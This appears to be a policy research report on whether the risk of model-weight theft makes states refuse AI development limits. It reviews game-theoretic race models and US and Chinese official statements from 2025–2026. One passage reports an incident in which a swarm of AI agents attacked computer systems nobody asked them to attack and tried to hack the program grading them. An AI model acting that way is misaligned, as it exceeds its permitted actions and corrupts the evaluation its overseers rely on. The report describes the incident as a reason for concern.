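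If t is between 1 and 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would now rather race while the other holds back than have both hold back. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in an assurance problem to fear alone, and defection in a prisoner's dilemma to fear and greed. Here the prospect of theft creates the greed by making restraint less rewarding than a one-sided race.

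The change also makes the problem harder to fix. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), any solution to a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance problem, but only some solutions to an assurance problem work in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the other member has stopped training would be enough at t = 0.5 but not at t = 1.5, unless better protection against thieves brought t down again.

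One member's fear of theft can also deter another from cooperating. A state with weaker models may have little worth stealing and need only the original 67 percent confidence. But if it suspects that the leading state fears theft enough to race, its confidence may drop below that level. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes a one-sided version of the game in which a player that would prefer to cooperate defects because it isn't sure what the other wants.

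Larger agreements need more trust, as *Escaping the State of Nature* also points out. Suppose three states must all hold back for any of them to benefit, and each thinks the other two are each 85 percent likely to do so, independently. The chance that both will is about 72 percent. That would be high enough to make joining the better choice if theft did no harm, but it is too low at t = 0.5.

### What these models leave out

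Some states may value a bigger lead more than safety. In the first model, keeping the lead is worth 1 whether a state races or joins, although a successful race would probably widen the lead. If the wider lead were worth 1.2, a state with a 5 percent risk of parity would value racing at about 1.04. Even an agreement with no theft is worth only 0.98, so the state would refuse to join however good its security was. The American leaders in *AI 2027* appear to think this way when they turn down China's offer.

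Racing may also change how rivals behave. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other states have reason to spy on the project or even attack it. A racing state would then face more theft attempts, which raise x_R, and a risk of war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a game from earlier work on military signaling to model a rival deciding whether to start a preventive conflict without knowing if the leading state would abuse a decisive advantage. Including such a conflict in the comparison would make racing less valuable and joining more attractive, unless the rival also feared a leader that had paused.

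The blog post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that protection against the most capable states would greatly slow both safety research and other AI research, which suggests a much greater loss than the 10 percent that Aschenbrenner was prepared to accept. A racing state loses part of its lead through that delay. A member of a limits agreement has already agreed to slow down, so it gives up less by tightening security.

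The risk of theft also grows with the length of the agreement. If thieves have a 5 percent chance of success each year, the chance that they succeed at least once in ten years is about 40 percent. The risk would accumulate in a race too, but each stolen model would soon be out of date. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* expect to get only one chance and debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. If an agreement had stopped all progress, they would have no better model to wait for.

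Estimating the chances of parity would be the hardest problem in practice. The three states in the first model can accept an extra risk of only 6 to 13 percentage points, and no government could predict the loss of its lead that accurately. Officials who saw the same intelligence and feared a catastrophe equally could still honestly disagree about whether to join.

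## What published models of AI races imply about theft

Researchers have published formal models of AI races since at least 2013. In nearly all of them, each competitor's capability comes from its own work, so nobody can steal a rival's AI model. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, mentions espionage in its introduction but leaves it out of its formal model. These models are still relevant to theft because a theft changes the capability gap between rivals, and the models predict how rivals behave when that gap is wide, narrow or hidden.

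### A model with leaks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modeling theft. In its model, a follower trails a leader by six months and advances by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. Gan doesn't separate theft from other kinds of leak, but treats better security as a way to slow diffusion. Many of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and none are estimates for real countries.

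Suppose the leader stops and the follower doesn't, as would happen if the follower were outside a limits agreement. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, which leaves the follower with its own slow research. If that research moves at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

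A follower that relies on leaks is therefore less of a threat to a paused leader than one that does its own research. Gan keeps the six-month lag and the follower's starting speed the same, and varies how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6 if diffusion supplies 41 percent of that progress, and to six months if it supplies none.

Stolen weights would close the whole gap at once. Gan doesn't model such a jump, but the same equations give a rough estimate of its effect. If an outsider steals the leader's model on the first day of a 36-month pause, it reaches parity 12 months earlier than it otherwise would. By the end of the pause, it has gone 26 percent of the way from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 21 percent without the theft. That difference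 amounts to a lead of only about two months, because the theft lets the outsider skip the work of its first 12 months, when it has the least computing power.

The leader then restarts and still finishes first, because the outsider's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. An outsider with as much computing power as the leader would finish long before the pause ended, in about 18 months with the stolen model or 20 without it. In both cases, the outsider's chips and researchers affect the outcome more than the theft does.

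Theft saves a follower the most time when members have stopped the other leaks. With no diffusion, Gan's original follower would need about 20 months to reach parity, and a theft would save all 20. Slowing diffusion still helps, though. Halving it lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and if the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent.

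Gan also models an agreement between the leader and the follower in which each pays for monitoring and either might secretly resume development. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. Deterring cheating gets harder as chips accumulate during the pause, because a cheating follower could catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. With Gan's assumed payoffs and costs, the agreement holds only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, so it can last until about month 19.

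A member that stole the other's model before cheating would start out as capable as its rival. Gan considers two rivals with equal capability and computing power. If simply passing the other is decisive, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If a lead must be worth 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the agreement can last until about month 12. A theft could therefore shorten an agreement or stop it from starting, though the effect would be smaller if the thief had less computing power than its rival.

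### Letting a rival draw level

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the leader may deliberately let its rival catch up. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to a top speed of one, and can change speed at any time. The **capability frontier** is the level of the more advanced firm. The **safety threshold** represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, and it rises at a constant rate g, which is below the top speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a **hazard**, a chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends their profits.

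A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's rises. Pacing means keeping the frontier level with the threshold. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

- **Only racing:** The hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even allowing for disaster.
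- **Racing or pacing:** The hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Both would do better by pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if the other will race regardless.
- **Only pacing:** The hazard is above (1 − g)α. The danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between those cutoffs, the firms face an assurance problem.

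Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may race a little further, but then stops until either the safety threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, if they are above the threshold, they both pause until it reaches them, then advance as it rises. If they are too far above it, waiting is not worthwhile and they race instead.

Fudenberg and Koh cap the speed of development, so a follower can't jump to parity by stealing a model. Their pacing strategy suggests what would happen if such a jump were possible. In one of their examples, the leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower is at 0.1. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold, and the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. With a theft, the follower would catch up sooner, and the leader's profit would immediately fall by about 10 percent. The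 hazard wouldn't change, because the frontier wouldn't have moved. The two firms would then pace together, as they would have done later without the theft.

A leader that expects to lose its lead to theft has less reason to race and might even stop.

This is almost the reverse of the four-step claim, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that parity costs the leader only some of its profit, whereas a government might see parity with a hostile state as a threat to its survival. The second is that the thief also fears disaster and stops when it draws level, which an outsider might not do. Fudenberg and Koh interpret the players as firms, although they think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China.

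The model also covers firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, which lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle region, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. With the values above (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9), the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.6 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09. In the low region no delay is short enough, and in the high region pacing can survive any delay.

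A state that secretly ran a stolen model would have a hidden capability of this kind, and could improve the copy before anyone responded. But spying can also help a state detect cheating sooner, by letting it see inside its rival's laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator track firms' unreleased models, which would give the same benefit without spying.

### When a smaller gap is more dangerous

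Parity looks much worse in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

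The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk, and extra teams usually do too. A state that had no advanced AI before it stole a model would in effect become an extra team. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry's resources among more competitors shifts those resources toward speed.

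Knowing each other's capabilities also tends to increase the danger, because a team that knows the race is close takes fewer precautions. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, its safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the second team then stole enough to match the leader and everyone knew, the lead would be zero, the winner would take no precautions and disaster would be certain. A secret theft would do less harm, because the leader would keep its safety level at 0.5 and the thief could win by setting its own just below that.

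*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. A parameter called decisiveness controls how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. States have a stronger incentive to cut corners when decisiveness is high.

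In this version, states that can see each other's capabilities are usually safer than states that know only their own. States compete less if they find that they are far apart, but cut back on safety if they find that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. With enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this happens above a decisiveness of about 6. To show the harm ignorance can do, they cite the US Air Force's belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The US built missiles quickly, and had learned by 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviets' four.

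Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the case where states know everyone's capabilities describes a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. But the spies in their model only reveal what a rival can do. If spies also stole the rival's best model, states would more often find that they were close in capability, which is when knowing this is dangerous. A thief could also add to the danger without winning the race, by running a risky model. In the version where states know nobody's capability, with enmity at 0.9, they put up to 45 percent less effort into safety if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

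Parity can also make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that choose in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that knows more can get the same performance with less risk. If the two are bitter enemies and the lagging state has a reasonable chance of winning with its current technology, it uses that technology despite the risk. Catching up lets it be more careful, so the danger falls. If hostility is only moderate or the lagging state's technology is too weak, that state waits until it has caught up, and the danger then rises.

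By this reasoning, theft by a capable and frustrated rival could make a race safer, and theft by a weak state could make it more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues briefly discuss what would happen if hackers outpaced defenders and great powers could no longer keep secrets. A state with a temporary advantage would then have reason to use it quickly, at greater risk. The four-step claim leaves out the possibility that a leader who expects to lose its best model might rush to use it, as well as refuse to sign an agreement.

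The models' results on parity differ mostly because of timing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that is barely ahead has to cut corners or lose. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can wait and learn. The second model is probably the better guide to an agreement lasting several years, although a government that expected the race to end within months might behave more like a team in the first.

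### When a member steals first

Aarne and Petrie's stability condition, used earlier as a test for joining, can also apply to a member that steals a model before breaking the agreement. With their main numbers (1 for keeping the agreement, 1.5 for winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe), the threshold for defecting is a 74 percent chance of winning. They expect quick detection could keep that chance close to 50 percent, so that a defector gains little.

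Suppose that the leading state has an 80 percent chance of winning if it defects first, and the trailing state has a 30 percent chance if it defects first instead. A theft then brings them level, and each has a 60 percent chance if it defects first. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the condition works.

| | Value of defecting before the theft | Value of defecting after the theft |
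|---|---|---|
| State ahead | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| State behind | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Before the theft, the leading state would rather defect from this agreement than keep it. Theft removes the advantage that made defecting attractive, so both states would then rather keep the agreement, which makes it more stable.

The result is fragile. It assumes the agreement is still worth 1 to a state that has just lost its lead. If the agreement is worth 0.8 to that state, it defects. If winning is worth 2, defecting after the theft is worth 1.08 to each state, more than the agreement's 1. A thief could also gain more than parity, for example by improving the stolen model in secret, and it would defect if that raised its chance of winning to 80 percent.

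Theft may be harder to detect than secret training. Aarne and Petrie point out that someone evading training rules would have to tamper with many chips, but might need to tamper with only one to extract a powerful model. Checks that keep a defector's advantage small could therefore fail to detect theft.

If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, an agreement is stable regardless of what anyone steals. When winning is worth 1.5, Aarne and Petrie's formula implies that even a state certain to win would not defect if the chance of catastrophe were above one-third. (Their text gives the cutoff as 1/1.5, or two-thirds, but the formula implies 1 − 1/1.5.) They admit that this is unrealistic, because a state sure of winning could slow down and take more care.

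Theft could also spoil a bargain between the two states. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to race. It is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that give up nuclear weapons. When the stakes are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A theft might help a distant follower by making its threat to race credible, or it might narrow the gap so much that no bargain works. It could also give the follower what the leader had been offering in return for restraint.

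### Why the models disagree

Greater hostility makes a race more dangerous in all three models that vary it. Gan, Fudenberg and Koh, and Aarne and Petrie all find that restraint is harder to maintain when a rival can advance unnoticed for longer. Those results support the worry about a thief that keeps its stolen model secret.

Gan finds that a very high risk of catastrophe can make a pause agreement harder to enforce, although greater risk usually favors restraint. If racing from the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart development. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it from cheating. The agreement becomes workable only after about six months of safety research have lowered the risk.

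Models of AI races differ on whether theft makes an agreement less likely. The result depends largely on how much the leader loses from parity, whether the thief also fears disaster, and how much the thief's own research can add to the stolen AI model. The four-step claim assumes that the leader loses a great deal from parity and that the outsider carries on regardless. Fudenberg and Koh assume nearly the opposite, so theft does little harm when added to their model.

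Theft makes racing less attractive too. *Against racing to AGI* lists weight theft as one way a state could lose its lead, and in one version of its payoff table, a state that races alone does no better than it would under joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman add that a US project to build superintelligence might provoke an attack if it succeeded in keeping spies out.

None of these models measures how real governments weigh theft. The researchers chose the payoffs themselves or took them from scenarios. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control in the model, which determine how tempting it is to cheat. The models also leave out the chance that a theft succeeds, the resources it takes and the consequences of getting caught. Estimating how much governments care about these things would require observing their choices, and no government has yet had to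 decide whether to keep an agreement of this kind.

Simulation games show how people behave when theft is an option. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in all its games. The theft was often secret, and victims frequently learned only near the end that they might have lost everything they had worked for. Players may steal more readily than governments would because they don't face the same diplomatic consequences. The four-step claim also depends on a leader foreseeing theft and refusing to sign because of it, but many of these players did not foresee it.

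## What governments give as their reasons for refusing limits

Governments have had few chances to refuse a limits agreement, because most proposals so far have been looser than that. Officials have responded to calls for a slowdown by the leading companies, for global AI rules and for "guardrails" that nobody has defined. Their objections mostly come down to five reasons:

- A rival would catch up or pull ahead through its own work.
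- A thief would steal the models of a state that held back.
- The proposal is a rival's attempt to contain them.
- Limits would cost too much.
- The danger isn't real.

Only the second supports the four-step claim, and only when an official gives it as a reason to refuse limits. An official who complains about stolen AI while threatening sanctions may well fear theft but hasn't said that this fear rules out an agreement.

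The table sorts six statements in which a senior official or a ministry resisted some kind of limit.

| Date | Speaker | Responding to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | JD Vance, US vice president | Calls for tighter AI regulation | Economic cost |
| September 13, 2026 | Donald Trump, US president | A proposed industry slowdown | A rival's progress; disbelief in the risk |
| September 13, 2026 | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House | The same proposal | A rival's progress |
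| September 14, 2026 | China's commerce ministry | The same proposal | Containment |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump | Global regulation of AI | Economic cost (it would stifle AI) |
| November 2026 | Trump | Possible new US safeguards | Economic cost |

None of the six gives theft as the reason. The sample is small, and three of the six concern a single essay by the head of an AI company.

### What the companies proposed

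On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense when people first suggested it in 2023, but that he supports one now for two reasons. The first is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its own successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

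His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support.
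3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Training and research would continue under this plan, so even its third step would require less than MIRI's draft treaty. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain that time without giving up the American lead.

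OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

None of these people can commit the United States to an agreement. But their support counts against the idea that the American government refused only to pass on its leading developers' objections, since three of those developers had just asked for the opposite.

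### Why Washington said no

On September 13, Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He allowed that guardrails were possible, but said that "negative forces" were raising the subject and "bringing up things that won't happen".

Johnson gave only the first of those reasons. He accepted that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but didn't want the country to lose its edge over China, which he said would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, instead called for action to slow the pace of development, and his party has since won control of Congress.

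David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company leaders that they were the ones setting the pace and could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. His reply fits none of the five reasons.

If Trump refuses limits because he fears China's progress, but accepts that a race is dangerous, proof that China had stopped or better protection against theft might change his mind. If he refuses because he thinks the danger is imaginary, securing model weights would help only if it removed all the extra risk of losing the lead.

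In September, Trump sounded as if he did not believe the risk of extinction from AI was real. He dismissed fears of it three days before he spoke in Ireland and called them a "hoax" the day after he spoke, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026).

By November Trump's tone had changed. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he still opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. He kept refusing limits after he had begun to talk about risks, so disbelief in those risks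 was probably not his only reason.

In the same month, a reporter asked Trump about working with Democrats on domestic AI rules. He said he wouldn't veto reasonable safeguards but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). His objection concerned American law, but it would apply more strongly to an international cap on training, which would directly disrupt the largest American companies' business plans.

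Trump also spoke of "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, which suggests that he objects to who makes the rules as well as to the burden they impose. On the same day he told Fox News that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. He may accept an agreement between two leaders but reject a treaty run by an international body.

### Where American officials do mention theft

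AI theft comes up often in American statements, usually with a promise to protect the technology or punish the thief. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, for example, Vance said that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities, and he promised to safeguard American AI and chips. He objected to regulation separately, on the grounds that too much of it "could kill a transformative industry". He didn't argue that the United States must avoid limits because others would steal its models.

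The accusations of 2026 were more specific and mostly about distillation. In April the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it calls adversarial distillation. On July 22, six days after the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of possible sanctions. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether companies like Moonshot were illegally using advanced American chips to train their models.

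These complaints show that the US government objects when a rival copies American technology, but they are only weak evidence for the four-step claim because they are not about stolen weights. A developer can restrict access to a model's outputs without any government refusing an agreement.

Fear of theft may be an unstated reason for refusing limits. Officials who want to keep the American lead rarely say how they expect to lose it, and theft is one way that could happen. An official who believes that China built Kimi K3 by copying Fable 5 might reasonably expect more copying if American companies slowed down. If officials reason this way, some of the statements in the table about a rival's progress are partly about theft.

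Bessent came closest to explaining what the lead is for. On November 20 he said that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His concern was what China's own models can do. In the same interview he said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips and their supporting technology.

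If Bessent is right about the chips, theft should worry Washington more than it seems to. A rival that is short of chips advances slowly on its own, so a stolen model would save it more time. Officials who reasoned this way would want to protect the weights above all, but the government's most visible recent step was to restrict chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. That policy is aimed mainly at China's own progress, but it would also limit what China could do with a stolen model, so it doesn't show whether Washington fears that progress or theft more.

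### Why Beijing objects

China's sharpest statement was also a reply to Amodei. His essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centers. China's commerce ministry treated one executive's personal essay as if it were American policy, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

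The state-run newspaper Global Times printed similar objections from three Chinese researchers, who don't speak for the government:

- Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy observer, said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, but wanted to use restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down and widen the American lead.
- Xiao Qian, from an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models are among Anthropic's rivals.
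- Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at the Shenzhen Institute, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Xiang's description of the plan is largely fair, since Amodei wants both cooperation and chip restrictions. Liu's remark helps explain why the ministry answered a company at all. If an AI company is part of a country's strategic strength, a foreign government has reason to treat proposals from the company's chief executive as hostile policy.

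The ministry objected to a slowdown that came with chip restrictions. How it would respond to a slowdown without them is unknown. China may also reject a freeze at today's levels because it would leave the country in second place.

In public, Xi sounds more open to limits than Trump. At a conference in Shanghai on July 17, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. At the White House on September 24, he said China and the United States could "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He raised human control again in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

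None of these remarks commits China to any cap. "Human control" could mean halting training, or just having a person approve what a system does. A country with weaker models also gives up less by calling for restraint, particularly when it expects the leading country to refuse.

Asked on September 28 whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's dislike of "globalist" rules would make the UN channel difficult.

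China's Ministry of State Security has also accused foreign spies of targeting its country's AI, so both governments publicly regard themselves as victims. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign spies have less to gain from stealing them. China's unreleased models and research secrets are more obvious targets. Like most of the American accusations, the ministry's was a security warning rather than an argument against limits.

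### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

Trump ruled out limits before the Washington meeting began. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also". Xi's remarks about human control that day suggest he was more interested in limits, but the two positions were close in practice because neither leader proposed one.

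At the summit, the US and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered the working-level contacts important. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. That leaves open whether a stolen model would qualify.

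*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government called it AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said in November.

Both called it the "next" exchange because officials had already held a first AI dialogue during trade talks shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

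On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

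It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that on November 17 the exchange was still due, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account says Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

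Trump told NBC afterward that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported a more definite agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation on an AI system's decision without human involvement.

These agreements can't test the four-step claim, because they don't require anyone to stop improving models. If the United States promises to keep people in charge of military decisions, a stolen American model still goes out of date as quickly as before. The same is true of the incident channel. The agreements show that the two governments can cooperate on AI while accusing each other of spying, but neither had to risk its lead.

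### How accusations of theft affect the talks

Theft could also hinder an agreement without being any state's reason for refusing one. A state that accuses another of copying its models may threaten sanctions, and the accused state may then cancel talks where they could have discussed limits.

In July 2026 analysts told Reuters that this might be about to happen. The charge against Moonshot came with Bessent's threat of sanctions and reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Beijing was considering restricting foreign users' access to Chinese models in retaliation. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and the September summit, depending on how many Chinese companies Washington targeted and how harshly.

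Officials held their first AI dialogue in September, the summit began on the planned date, and the two governments announced the incident channel. That same month, three American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation.

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite even more friction. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier, and China had dismissed as groundless allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss the matter. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He said early results in farm trade could build trust.

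The accusations did not stop the 2026 talks, but they may have made the talks less ambitious. Governments that trusted each other more might have agreed to something stronger than an exchange of views. There is no way to tell from the outcome, because Trump had already rejected guardrails for reasons of his own.

The accusations may do more harm by reinforcing China's own stated reason for objecting. American officials present sanctions and chip controls as a response to theft and smuggling, but Chinese officials can see them as containment, and can see a safety proposal that arrives alongside them the same way. Washington's fear of copying would then make Beijing less willing to accept limits, even if neither government ever cited theft as a reason to refuse.

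Better security for model weights would do little to resolve the disputes of 2026, which were about distillation and access to chips. Both disputes could continue even if nobody ever stole a model's weights.

### The Paris Call and the middle powers

Most countries have no frontier models to limit or to protect from theft, so a limits agreement would require much less of them than of the United States or China. Their statements have been about governance in general.

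In February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. The British government said that the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address harder questions of national security. But it didn't mention stolen models, and the declaration would not have limited AI development.

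France tried again in November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

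The absence of the United States and China is hard to interpret. The American absence fits Trump's opposition to international regulation, and the Chinese absence fits the preference for the United Nations that Guo had expressed six weeks earlier. Both explanations are guesses based on what officials said on other occasions. Fear of theft explains neither absence well, because a promise to test models and share warnings would not have made a stolen copy more valuable.

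### What officials may be leaving out

A public statement shows which reason an official was willing to give to a particular audience. Trump answered the September proposal in a few words to reporters at a golf tournament, two months before elections in which AI was an issue. "Whoever wins AI wins" suits that setting better than an explanation of computer security would. Leaders also exaggerate to improve their bargaining position, and they may refuse in public what they would consider in private if offered enough in return.

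Governments have reasons to keep quiet about weak security. A government that said "we can't slow down, because our companies can't protect their models" would be telling every intelligence service that the models are easy to steal. If it knew a rival had already stolen one, it might want to hide that knowledge. Theft could therefore be a major concern in classified discussions even if officials rarely mention it in speeches.

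On the other hand, American officials have spoken openly about theft. They have accused Chinese companies by name, threatened sanctions and published an advisory. The argument that poor security makes restraint too dangerous has been public since Aschenbrenner published his essays in 2024, and it would have been a respectable reason to reject a slowdown. Trump and Johnson both had the chance to use it in September but talked about China's progress instead. This is some evidence that theft was not their main concern, though we can infer little from it about what their intelligence advisers think.

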